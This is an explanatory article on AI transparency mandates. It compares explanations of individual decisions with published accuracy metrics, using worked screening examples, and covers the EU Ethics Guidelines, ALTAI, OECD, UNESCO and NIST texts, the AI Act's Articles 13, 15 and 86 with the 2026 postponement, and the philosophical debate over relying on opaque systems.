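# AI transparency mandates: explainability or published quality metrics

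## What explanations and quality metrics tell the people who rely on AI

AI transparency mandates are laws and official guidelines that require organisations to disclose information about the artificial intelligence systems they build or use. A mandate can require a bank to explain why its software scored a loan applicant as a bad risk, or require the software's maker to publish how often such scores are wrong. The European Union's 2019 Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI call firmly for explanations but mention performance figures only as something an organisation could communicate. The later EU AI Act makes accuracy figures compulsory for high-risk systems.

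Explainability is the degree to which people can learn why a system gave a particular output, or how it behaves in general. A quality metric is a number, such as an error rate, that summarises how well a system performs on a defined test. Liao and Vaughan (2023), in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, distinguish understanding how a system works (mechanistic) from understanding what it can do (functional). Most explanations support mechanistic understanding, while most metrics support functional understanding.

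The difference that matters more to people who rely on AI is that the explanations they receive usually concern a single decision, while a metric always concerns a whole system, because an error rate has to be calculated from many cases. People therefore can't tell from a 10% error rate whether today's output is wrong, or from the reasons for that output how often the system errs.

### Who relies on an AI system, and for what

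The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system and puts it on the market. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work, such as a hospital, bank or employer, and its staff work with the outputs. End-users operate a system for themselves, as the customer of a symptom-checking app does. Affected persons are people who are subject to a decision made with the system's help, whether or not they use the system themselves. All of these except the provider are downstream users, meaning people or organisations that rely on a system someone else built or live with its consequences.

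A deployer has to decide whether to buy a system and where to use it. The US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) gives the example of an employer who wants help with hiring and needs to know whether the population in the training data resembles its own applicants. The provider cannot always determine this alone, since developers may know little about where customers will use their products. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must give its deployers instructions for use that include this kind of information.

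A nurse or loan officer who already uses the system only has to decide whether to follow a given output. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. The person affected by the decision gets involved even later, often after a refusal. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, list three things an explanation could do for that person: help them understand the decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show what would have to change for a better result next time.

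One person may need both kinds of information at different times. Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, describe a doctor who wants an overview of a risk-assessment system when first learning to use it, and the reasoning behind a patient's score when treating that patient. In earlier interviews with 20 designers, Liao and other colleagues had gathered more than 50 questions that users ask about AI, and questions about the system's performance formed a separate category from "why" and "why not". Liao and Varshney therefore prefer a broad definition of explainability that includes performance figures. That definition suits software design, but a law requiring "explainability" in this broad sense would leave unclear whether anyone must publish an error rate.

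In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people of the kinds such systems affect, including job-seekers, employment counsellors, retired people and care workers. Each participant heard about either an algorithm that predicts employment prospects or a health wristband for elderly people, questioned a researcher in two fifteen-minute rounds, and voted on whether to adopt the system. The participants asked 51 questions about errors, limitations and reliability, 31 about the features the system considers, and 18 about why anyone wanted to deploy it. They asked about errors and limitations unprompted, but asked about reliability only after the researchers handed out a list of sample questions. Only six questions concerned how the system would treat a specific case, probably partly because participants were voting on adoption, as a deployer would, and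 no system had just refused them anything.

Explanations of single outputs have not always gone to the people they concern. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) found through interviews that their users were overwhelmingly engineers and data scientists checking models before release.

### Kinds of explanation

The most direct way to make AI explainable is to use an interpretable model, one simple enough for people to follow its calculation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a model that predicts re-arrest using three rules about age and number of past crimes. She says it is as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions and that needs more than 130 factors. COMPAS leaves out how serious the current crime is, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this. They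 would be unlikely to miss such an omission if they had three printed rules to read.

Many models are too complicated to read in this way. A deep neural network may pass its inputs through millions of numerical weights. Developers of such models use post hoc explanation, in which a separate method produces an account of the model's output after training. One common form, feature attribution, scores how much each input feature contributed to the output. It might show how much a patient's high blood glucose raised her risk estimate and how much her age lowered it. Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, estimate these scores without revealing the model's own calculation.

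A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the output to be different. In the standard example from Wachter and colleagues, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and adds that it would have granted the loan at £45,000. To compute such a statement, they take the model f and the person's data x, fix a desired output y′, and search for altered data x′ that make the following sum as small as possible:

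λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term shrinks as the model's output approaches the desired one. The second is a distance that keeps the altered person close to the real one. The search repeats with a larger λ until the output is near enough to y′.

A counterfactual explanation depends heavily on how the distance between cases is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, admission-test score and race. For one student with a slightly above-average prediction, they asked what would have made it exactly average. With a plain squared distance, the student's grade average would have had to be 1.5 instead of 3.1, with the test score almost unchanged. A distance that scales each feature by its typical spread left the grade average unchanged and lowered the test score from 39 to 34. Both answers are correct.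 For the two Black students in the sample, the search also changed their race to white, which exposed a dependence on race that no overall accuracy figure would have revealed.

Lenders in the United States have long given applicants a statement of reasons, which is less exact than a counterfactual explanation. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) compares the statement "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" with the counterfactual "Had you earned $5,000 more, your request for credit would have been approved". A statement of reasons identifies what counted against the applicant, but it can be as brief as "length of residence", without saying how far short the applicant fell or even in which direction. A counterfactual gives the applicant a target, but it can omit a feature that weighed heavily if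 a smaller change to another feature would have led to approval. The target can also mislead, because an applicant who changes jobs to earn the extra $5,000 resets their length of employment, and a model that also uses that feature may refuse them again.

Any post hoc explanation may not be fully faithful, meaning that it may not accurately reflect what drove the model's output. Rudin argues that some gap is unavoidable, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model. Even an explanation that closely matches the model's outputs can be wrong about how the model produced them. An explanatory model might reproduce COMPAS's predictions by using race, while COMPAS itself may not depend on race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history in the data. If so, the explanation would mislead a defendant who read it. Liao and Varshney are more accepting of approximation.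 They say a rough rule is often enough for someone who wants to anticipate a system's behaviour, though someone diagnosing a fault needs the actual chain of causes.

### Quality metrics, with a worked example

Suppose a hospital runs a screening tool on 10,000 patients, of whom 2% have the disease. The tool flags 90% of the patients who have the disease (its sensitivity) and correctly doesn't flag 90% of those who don't (its specificity). A table that sorts the patients by the tool's prediction and by whether they have the disease is called a confusion matrix.

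| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Well | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,160 | 8,840 | 10,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the tool classifies correctly, here 180 plus 8,820 out of 10,000, or 90%. A tool that flagged nobody would miss every ill patient but be right about all 9,800 healthy ones, for an accuracy of 98%. It would score higher because accuracy counts a missed illness and a false alarm equally.

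Doctors rarely give missed cases and false alarms equal weight. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) discuss ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Clinicians often operate more extensively once that chance reaches 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. By the same reasoning, the screening tool, which raises 980 false alarms to find 180 cases, does more good than flagging nobody if the benefit of finding one case outweighs the harm of about 5.4 false alarms. Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 performance measures and warned against 15 of them, including plain accuracy. If a law requires only "accuracy", developers could therefore comply by publishing a figure that specialists advise against using.

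The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are ill. For the screening tool it is 180 out of 1,160, or 15.5%. It tells a doctor how likely a flagged patient is to be ill, whereas sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the tool flags. The positive predictive value also depends on how common the disease is. If 10% of the 10,000 patients were ill, the same tool would find 900 cases and raise 900 false alarms, and its positive predictive value would be 50%.

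Real tools show the same pattern. *Cardiac amyloidosis detection from a single echocardiographic video clip* gives developers' results for an AI tool that screens for cardiac amyloidosis, a rare heart disease. On data in which about 1% of patients had the disease, the tool's sensitivity was 89.0% and its specificity was 96.2%, but its positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the disease, was 24.0%. *Impact of Case and Control Selection on Training Artificial Intelligence Screening* estimates that another amyloidosis tool, at one setting, would flag 275 of every 10,000 patients, 18 of whom would have the disease. Providers may be unable to promise a positive predictive value in advance, because data on how common the disease is are limited, as *International Validation of Echocardiographic Artificial Intelligence Amyloid Detection Algorithm* notes. A provider can measure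 sensitivity and specificity on test patients, but a hospital needs to know how common the disease is among its own patients before it can say how likely a flagged patient is to have it.

Most such tools compute a score and flag everyone above a threshold. The AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on which threshold is chosen. It is the chance that the system scores a random true case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. ADNEX reached 0.91 in a test on 894 women. But the AUC reflects only the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, while a woman almost certain to have cancer would seem to be at negligible risk.

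A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that among patients with a stated risk of 10%, about 10 in 100 turn out to have the disease. ADNEX underestimated risk, as the test group contained 23% more cancers than its probabilities implied. Poor calibration can greatly change how many people are treated. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models of ten-year heart risk that researchers tested on two million British patients. Their AUCs were almost equal, at 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for a version of the Framingham score. But the Framingham version overestimated risk, so at the usual threshold of 20% it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, against 110 for QRISK2. A buyer who saw only the AUCs would have had a slight reason to choose the Framingham version, despite its worse calibration.

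Any of these figures can hide differences between groups. Suppose 150 of the 200 ill patients in the worked example belong to one ethnic group and 50 to another, and the tool finds 144 in the larger group and 36 in the smaller. Overall sensitivity is still 90%, but it is 96% for the larger group and 72% for the smaller. Publishing metrics by subgroup shows this gap to a hospital that mainly serves the smaller group, provided the test included enough people from that group to give a stable figure.

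### What an explanation adds for one patient

Wachter and colleagues also trained a network to give women of Pima heritage a diabetes risk score between 0 and 1, based on eight measurements including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. They then computed which changes to individual women's measurements would have brought their scores to about 0.5. One woman's score would have been about 0.5 if her serum insulin level two hours into the test had been 154.3. For another woman, both insulin and blood glucose had to change.

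A statement like this gives the woman and her doctor a reason to check her insulin level, because a typing error by the laboratory could have decided the score. The statement is not medical advice, however. The calculation treats the eight measurements as independent and does not model what causes diabetes, so it offers no evidence that lowering her insulin would lower her risk.

It also doesn't show whether the score was right. If the hospital in the worked example attached such a statement to each of its 1,160 flags, the 180 ill patients and the 980 healthy ones would all receive statements in the same form and with the same precision. Rudin gives an extreme case from image recognition, where a common method highlights the parts of a picture that a network attends to. On one photograph of a dog, the highlights for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked essentially the same, and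 explanations of this kind could stay identical even for a model that was always wrong. A doctor may still catch a false alarm when the named reason is absurd, but only experiments can show how often doctors do so.

The positive predictive value adds information missing from the statement, which is that about one flag in six is a true case. A doctor who knows this will order a second test before alarming anyone. But the value is 15.5% for every flagged patient, so the woman whose insulin level was mistyped cannot discover the mistake from it. A well-calibrated probability is more specific to her because it varies between patients, but it also gives her no fact to dispute.

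### The policy question

A law requiring every disclosure to everyone would have to serve readers with different needs. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) observes that the formal, rigorous documentation regulators and auditors want may conflict with the simplicity end-users look for. The course notes in PyKale's *Machine learning transparency* list further problems: too much detail can cause undue distrust, knowledge of a fraud detector's logic can help fraudsters evade it, and some information is commercially sensitive. The notes add that such objections usually apply to particular facts and readers, and seldom to disclosure as a whole.

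Language models, the systems behind chatbots, complicate both kinds of mandate. Unlike a screening tool, which has one task and a right answer for each patient, a language model has open-ended uses, so somebody must first decide what to test. Liao and Vaughan ask whom an evaluation is for and what purpose it serves. In their example of a search engine built on a language model, test results for the model may help the engineers who build on it but be irrelevant to an auditor who has to judge the finished search engine.

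In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) apply a similar test to company reporting. They ask what to publish, for whom, and to inform which decisions. Applied to mandates, the test yields quite different rules. One rule might require providers to give hospitals sensitivity, specificity and subgroup figures before purchase, so that hospitals can choose between tools. Another might require a bank to give a refused applicant its reasons, so that the applicant can contest the decision. The policy question is which of these disclosures the law should require, who should receive them from the provider or deployer, and which decision each is meant to improve.

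## What the EU guidelines, similar documents and the AI Act ask for

The European Union's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI are voluntary, but its AI Act is binding. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to give deployers accuracy figures. Providers must also give deployers information for explaining the system's outputs, but only "where applicable". Affected people can demand an explanation under the Act but have no matching right to the accuracy figures.

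### The 2019 Ethics Guidelines

In June 2018 the European Commission set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI and asked it for ethical guidance. Smuha, who coordinated the group, describes the drafting in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The group's 52 members, from 28 countries, wanted to give practical instructions because a voluntary list of principles could easily become a public-relations exercise for the companies that signed up to it.

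The final text of the Guidelines, published on 8 April 2019, sets out four ethical principles, then seven requirements, then a list of assessment questions. It covers explanations and accuracy figures in different parts. Explicability is one of the four principles, and explainability is part of the transparency requirement. Accuracy is part of the technical robustness and safety requirement, along with resilience against attack. The transparency requirement mentions telling people the level of accuracy only as something that communication could include.

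The group took the word "explicability" from AI4People, an earlier ethics project that had introduced it to cover both transparency and accountability. Under this principle, organisations should be open about what a system is for and what it can do, and should be able to explain its decisions, as far as possible, to the people directly and indirectly affected. The group reasoned that people cannot properly contest a decision without this information.

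Under the firmer explainability paragraph, people should be able to demand a suitable explanation of how an AI system reaches its decisions whenever it has a significant impact on their lives. The explanation should be timely and suited to its reader, who may be a layperson, a regulator or a researcher. The organisation should also be able to explain how far the system shapes its decisions and why it uses the system. The paragraph doesn't specify whether the provider or the deployer must provide these explanations.

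The communication paragraph deals first with telling people that they are interacting with a machine. It adds that practitioners and end-users should learn the system's capabilities and limitations, and that this "could encompass" its level of accuracy. The accuracy figure is therefore optional, and its intended readers do not include people who are merely subject to a decision. Under the Guidelines, a refused loan applicant could demand an explanation but would have no claim to an error rate that the bank might receive. The summary on the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page is slightly stronger, stating that people "must be informed of the system's capabilities and limitations", but its transparency requirement does not include accuracy.

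The accuracy paragraph contains a more demanding idea, that a system which cannot avoid occasional wrong predictions should be able to indicate how likely these errors are. A screening tool could do this with a well-calibrated probability for each patient. But the sentence covers only what the system should be able to do and gives no one a right to see the result. A provider might also conclude that one overall error rate is enough, since the group did not define what kind of indication it meant.

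Two qualifications weaken the demand for explanations. First, for black-box models, where nobody can work out why the model produced a particular output, the group accepted substitutes: traceability (records of the data and steps behind an output), auditability, and transparent communication about what the system can do. For these models, performance information that an organisation could communicate anyway becomes part of what replaces the explanation. Second, the acceptable degree of opacity depends on how much harm a wrong output would cause, so a shopping recommendation needs less explanation than a parole decision.

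The other qualification is a trade-off between explainability and accuracy. The group wrote that increasing either one may reduce the other. It did not limit how much explainability a developer may give up, or require the developer to show that a simpler model would have done worse. This matters because the trade-off is disputed. Rudin's three-rule model of re-arrest is simple but no less accurate, and researchers have tested whether the trade-off holds on other data.

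### The 2018 draft and the 2020 assessment list

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) had ten requirements and was stricter than the final Guidelines about both kinds of disclosure. On performance, it required "that the accuracy of results can be confirmed and reproduced by independent evaluation". The final Guidelines keep reproducibility but provide for independent scrutiny mainly through audits, under the accountability requirement. An audit can examine accuracy, but it can also cover only records, data or design, without repeating the performance test.

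The draft called for laypeople to understand "the causality of the algorithmic decision-making process" whenever a system significantly affected people's lives. A counterfactual statement would probably not meet this high standard, because it describes only part of the model's calculation. The final text calls for a suitable explanation on demand, which an organisation can supply even if the layperson does not understand it.

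The draft was also hard to reconcile with the technology of the time. Its passage on explanation research made trustworthiness depend on understanding why a system behaved as it did, then described this as an open challenge for neural networks. On a strict reading, no neural network could have been trustworthy. The final version removes that difficulty by accepting other measures in place of explanations for black-box models, but this makes its demand weaker.

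Under transparency, the draft's assessment list had a question about the measures taken to inform people of a product's accuracy right next to one about the reasons behind its outcomes. Another question in the list was about which definition of accuracy applied in the context and how the organisation measured it.

The consultation on the draft drew more than 500 comments, and organisations then tried out the assessment list in the final Guidelines between June and December 2019. In July 2020 the group published a revised version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). It is a self-assessment, so no outside body checks the answers. Organisations first consider fundamental rights and then work through the seven requirements, according to Inside Global Tech's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020).

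ALTAI is firmer about performance than the Guidelines it implements. Its accuracy questions, reprinted in *Human Agency and Oversight*, include whether the organisation has made sure that end-users and "subjects" are properly told what accuracy to expect. Subjects are the people a system affects, whom the Guidelines' paragraph on communication leaves out. A footnote warns that accuracy may be the wrong metric and suggests looking at false positives, false negatives and the F1 score. It concludes that communicating accuracy metrics is "key" because users' confidence depends on how well their expectations match the system's actual performance.

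The F1 score combines the positive predictive value (PPV) with sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity)

The hospital's screening tool has a PPV of 15.5% and a sensitivity of 90%, which gives an F1 of about 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its accuracy is 90%. Both F1 and accuracy come from the same confusion matrix, but a buyer who saw only the F1 would get a very different impression of the tool from one who saw only the accuracy.

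ALTAI's glossary, reprinted in *Accountability*, informally defines accuracy as the fraction of predictions that a model got right, and lets the choice of metric depend on the task. It also defines a confidence score as a number that expresses how uncertain the system is about one output, which is close to the indication of likely errors in the 2019 accuracy paragraph. ALTAI covers explanations comparatively briefly. It asks whether the organisation explained the system's decisions to users and whether it keeps surveying users to see if they understand. The second question concerns the effect of an explanation, which the Guidelines did not examine.

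### The OECD, UNESCO and NIST

By 2019 many governments, companies and associations had written principles for AI. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) reviewed 84 such documents and found transparency in 73 of them, more than any other principle. It counted explainability, interpretability, communication and disclosure as transparency, so the figure shows broad support for some form of transparency but not how many documents asked for error rates.

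The best-known intergovernmental text is the AI Principles, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024. Under the current wording of *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, organisations should foster a general understanding of AI systems, "including their capabilities and limitations". They should also give affected people plain information on the data, factors or logic behind an output, "where feasible and useful". A separate item, without that condition, covers information that lets people harmed by an output challenge it. Accuracy does not appear in the principle, though an organisation could hardly describe a system's limitations honestly without some account of its errors.

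The OECD's rationale for the principle explains the trade-off that the EU group had only asserted. To make a system explainable, developers may have to reduce its variables to a number people can follow, which may make it less accurate on complex problems. The OECD adds that explanations can endanger privacy and security and can burden small companies. It suggests several forms of explanation, including an account of why similar-looking circumstances led to a different outcome, which could be quite useful to someone who was refused a loan that a colleague got. The OECD generally doesn't include disclosing source code or datasets in what it means by transparency, partly because they would be too technical to help.

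UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its member states adopted in 2021, goes further for people affected by decisions. They should be told when a decision is based on an algorithm, be able to request information explaining it, and have access to the reasons if it affects their rights and freedoms. They should also be able to make submissions to a staff member who can review the decision. Where a system seriously threatens human rights, transparency may extend to code or datasets, which the OECD generally excludes. The passage on transparency mentions assurances about safety and fairness but does not call for published error rates.

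The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treated explainability as something to measure. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) proposed that a system should give a reason for its output, that the intended reader should be able to understand the reason, and that it should correctly reflect how the system produced the output. They called the last property explanation accuracy and distinguished it from decision accuracy, which is whether the output was right. None of the EU texts from 2018 to 2020 draws this distinction as clearly. It matters for any mandate because a system can reach the right decision and misstate how it did so, or correctly explain how it reached a wrong one.

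The fourth principle, knowledge limits, is that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it has enough confidence in its output. For example, a bird species classifier given a picture of an apple should report that it found no bird. This principle makes a form of reliability information part of the definition of explainability. NIST's later AI Risk Management Framework (2023), also voluntary, treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other qualities of a trustworthy system. It recommends that organisations always pair accuracy measurements with realistic test sets and a description of the test method, and that they document both.

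### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its transparency rules concern high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, education and border control. The second covers products regulated by the laws listed in Annex I. An AI system can be high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one. The hospital's screening tool would normally belong to this second group, as a medical device.

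Article 13 governs what the provider tells the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 13* page gives the wording as of 27 July 2026. The article's opening paragraph requires the system to be designed to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The article then lists what the instructions for use must contain, with conditions that vary by item.

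Every provider must in all cases state the level of accuracy, "including its metrics", against which it tested the system and which deployers can expect, along with any known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level. For a screening tool, a change in how common the disease is would probably count as such a circumstance, since it alters the positive predictive value. Providers must report performance for specific groups of people only "when appropriate". A hospital that mainly serves one ethnic group would want the sensitivity for that group, but the provider has some room to argue that the overall figure is enough.

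The items on explanation carry more conditions. "Where applicable", the instructions must describe the system's technical capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output, and must include information that helps deployers interpret the output. On a plain reading, a provider whose system has no explanation function may have nothing to describe. The provider must still describe the measures for human oversight, including technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs, and the general design rule applies to every high-risk system. The Act requires providers to state an accuracy level, which someone can check, but it does not define how well a deployer must be able to interpret an output.

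Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and Article 15(3) repeats the duty on providers to declare accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. The article doesn't set a minimum level or specify a metric. The provider of the screening tool could comply by reporting its 90% accuracy, but sensitivity and specificity would be more informative, and the word "relevant" gives a regulator some basis for insisting on them. Choosing the metric and the threshold involves value judgements, such as how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed case, and the Act initially leaves these to the provider.

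The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose without creating duties of their own, give equal weight to both kinds of information. Recital 72 says deployers should be able to understand how a system works and evaluate it, and Recital 74 urges providers to communicate performance metrics to them (both as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu). The order of priority comes from the articles, and perhaps from the fact that providers can always measure performance, even when they can't explain an output.

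Regulators get more information than deployers. The technical documentation that a provider must keep for them covers the testing procedures, the metrics and the degree of accuracy for the groups on which the system is meant to be used. Article 13 requires group figures for deployers only "when appropriate", but the documentation requirement has no such qualifier. An authority can therefore see a gap in accuracy between groups that the provider chose not to mention to hospitals.

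### Who receives what

Article 86 gives affected people the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the deployer bases a decision on the system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

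The right under Article 86 covers only the uses in Annex III, except critical infrastructure such as power and water supply. It also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, as the General Data Protection Regulation does for some automated decisions. A rejected job applicant has a claim under Article 86, but a patient worried about a flag from a hospital's screening tool probably does not, because the tool is high-risk as a medical device and not as an Annex III use.

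The deployer who has to explain a decision may lack the information to do so. An employer can describe how it used a ranking tool, for example that it interviewed only the top 50 candidates. To explain why an applicant came 51st, it needs information from the provider, which Article 13 guarantees only "where applicable". The employer might have a precise accuracy figure, which Article 86 does not oblige it to share, but little to tell the applicant about the ranking.

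Applicants may still be able to find the figures, but they would need to know which product the employer used. Providers of most Annex III systems must register them in a public EU database and upload the instructions for use, which contain the accuracy metrics. Providers of systems for law enforcement, migration and border control do not have to upload the instructions, although the people affected by these systems may have the most at stake. The registration requirement does not cover medical devices and other Annex I products.

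General-purpose models, such as language models, have separate rules, which began to apply in August 2025. Under Article 53, the provider of such a model must give documentation to companies that want to build it into their own systems, so that they understand its capabilities and limitations. The minimum contents, listed in Annex XII, include intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats, licence and information on training data, but not test results. The provider of a model with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones, must document its evaluation results for the EU's AI Office, but not for the companies that build on the model. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the documentation duty.

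A company that builds a hiring tool on a language model must therefore measure the finished tool's accuracy itself before it can fill in the instructions for use. That is probably right in principle, since the underlying model's scores would be a poor guide to how well the tool ranks applicants. But the company must first choose a model, and the information it gets under Annex XII to help it choose includes the parameter count but no error rate.

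| Information | Who must provide it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy level and metrics of a high-risk system | Provider | Deployer; also the public for most Annex III uses |
| Performance for specific groups | Provider, "when appropriate" | Deployer |
| System's capabilities to help explain its output | Provider, "where applicable" | Deployer |
| System's role and main elements of a decision | Deployer, on request | Affected person, for most Annex III uses |
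| Description of a general-purpose model | Model provider | Companies that build on the model |
| Evaluation results for a model with systemic risk | Model provider | AI Office |

### The new timetable

Most of the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council decided on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July and was published in the Official Journal on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for Annex III uses.

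The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, Articles 13 and 15, and the duties of providers and deployers. Article 86, which gives the right to an explanation, is in Chapter IX, and the recital that explains the new dates does not include it. On that basis, the right has applied since August 2026. Applicants may not be able to do much with it before December 2027, because it depends on a system being high-risk and the rules for classifying systems do not yet apply.

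Older systems may be exempt for longer. If a provider has lawfully put even one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Under the 2024 text, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but a private clinic could still buy an unchanged screening tool in 2031 without an accuracy declaration under the AI Act. This gives providers a reason not to redesign a tool to make it more accurate, because a significant redesign would require them to publish its accuracy.

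The amendment also leaves it uncertain whether the AI Act's transparency rules will apply in full to medical devices and some other products. Where a product law already gives equivalent protection, the Commission may limit the corresponding duties under the Act, which could in principle include the transparency duties.

### The missing standards

The European Union justified the delay mainly by the lack of technical standards, along with the slow appointment of national authorities. The Act relies heavily on harmonised standards to turn words in its articles like "appropriate" and "relevant" into procedures. Once the Commission has cited a harmonised standard in the Official Journal, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards, with transparency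 and accuracy as separate subjects. In July 2026 the amending regulation still described the standards as late.

Other technical documents do not carry this presumption. ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022) sets out how to measure and report the performance of classification models, and ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) describes approaches to explainability. *TS 104 224*, from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), covers explicability and transparency. The *Accuracy guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, includes an annex of accuracy metrics, a self-assessment questionnaire and a model card, a short standard form that describes a model. A provider can use the guideline to prepare its instructions for use, but has no assurance that regulators in other countries will accept the result.

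The Act's breadth is part of the difficulty. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, examines Articles 13 and 15 and argues that criteria general enough for every high-risk system are hard to make useful for any of them. A credit-scoring system and a tumour detector need different metrics, and different people read the results. CERRE therefore proposes setting only the main categories of information and some shared principles for the whole Act. Someone would still have to decide for each sector, for example, whether a hospital should see sensitivity or calibration and what a bank must be able to tell an applicant.

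## The arguments: tested reliability against reasons for decisions

Suppose a benefits agency runs a fraud detector with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity on 10,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. The detector catches 95 of the 100 fraudulent claims, but it also flags 5% of the 9,900 honest ones, or 495. It therefore flags 590 claims in total, and about five in six of them are honest.

The agency would learn about this from a published error rate, whereas a statement of reasons would give each person on the list something to dispute. Philosophers, doctors and lawyers disagree about which matters more. Defenders of metrics think people may rely on a system that nobody understands if tests have shown it is accurate enough. Defenders of explanations reply that an accurate system does not guarantee good decisions, and that people can demand reasons even for a decision that is probably right.

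### Why tested accuracy might be enough

Anyone who acts on a system's output needs to know how far to rely on it. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) start from doctors' duty not to give a treatment without reliable knowledge that it is likely to help. They argue that an opaque system can supply such knowledge, a view they call computational reliabilism. If an algorithm produces trustworthy results most of the time, its users have good grounds to believe the next result, even if none of them can follow the calculation. In the paper's example, hospital staff may believe that a chemotherapy dose is right because the program that calculated it is reliable.

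Believing a result is not a sufficient reason to act on it. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups accept the warning and put safety first. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, credit Durán and Jongsma with recognising this limit but still see reasons for fear.

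An explanation would leave much of the same gap, because the doctors disagree about which risk is worse, not about why the alarm went off. The benefits agency likewise has to decide whether stopping 95 frauds is worth delaying payments to 495 honest people.

The philosopher Alex John London argued in a 2019 essay on black-box medical decisions that tests often give better grounds for reliance than theories do. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieved pain. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as possible from cancer patients because they had a plausible theory that this would prevent recurrence, until clinical trials refuted it. London concludes that where knowledge of causes is poor, putting explainability ahead of accuracy harms patients whose diseases go undiagnosed. Buijsman (2026) sets out to answer London's essay, among other works,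 in *Accuracy is not all you need!*.

A system can do well in a test for a bad reason. *It is not "accuracy vs. explainability"* (Petkovic, 2022) describes medical imaging systems that seemed very accurate but had learned to recognise the type of X-ray machine, because sick and healthy patients had consistently gone to different machines. Researchers discovered the fault with explanation methods. Testing on more images collected in the same way would not have revealed it. Petkovic therefore wants developers and outside certifiers to check which features a system uses as well as how often it is right.

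London recommends more testing, on several datasets that reflect the variety of places where people will use the system, and approval only for the specific task tested. Durán and Jongsma also judge reliability by more than a test score. They look for agreement with known solutions and experimental data, results that don't depend on quirks of the model, a record of successful use, and the judgement of experts. Buijsman illustrates the role of expert judgement with a system that scores people's "criminality" from photographs of their faces. It might pass an accuracy test, but experts would reject it because facial structure is not a reliable sign of criminality.

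The experts in that example only need to know what goes into the system. To reject the X-ray systems, they would have needed to know which information in the images the systems used. Durán and Jongsma seem to accept this point, though not very consistently. They present computational reliabilism as a theory that doesn't require transparency, then call transparency necessary, but not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable. They don't explain how the two claims fit together.

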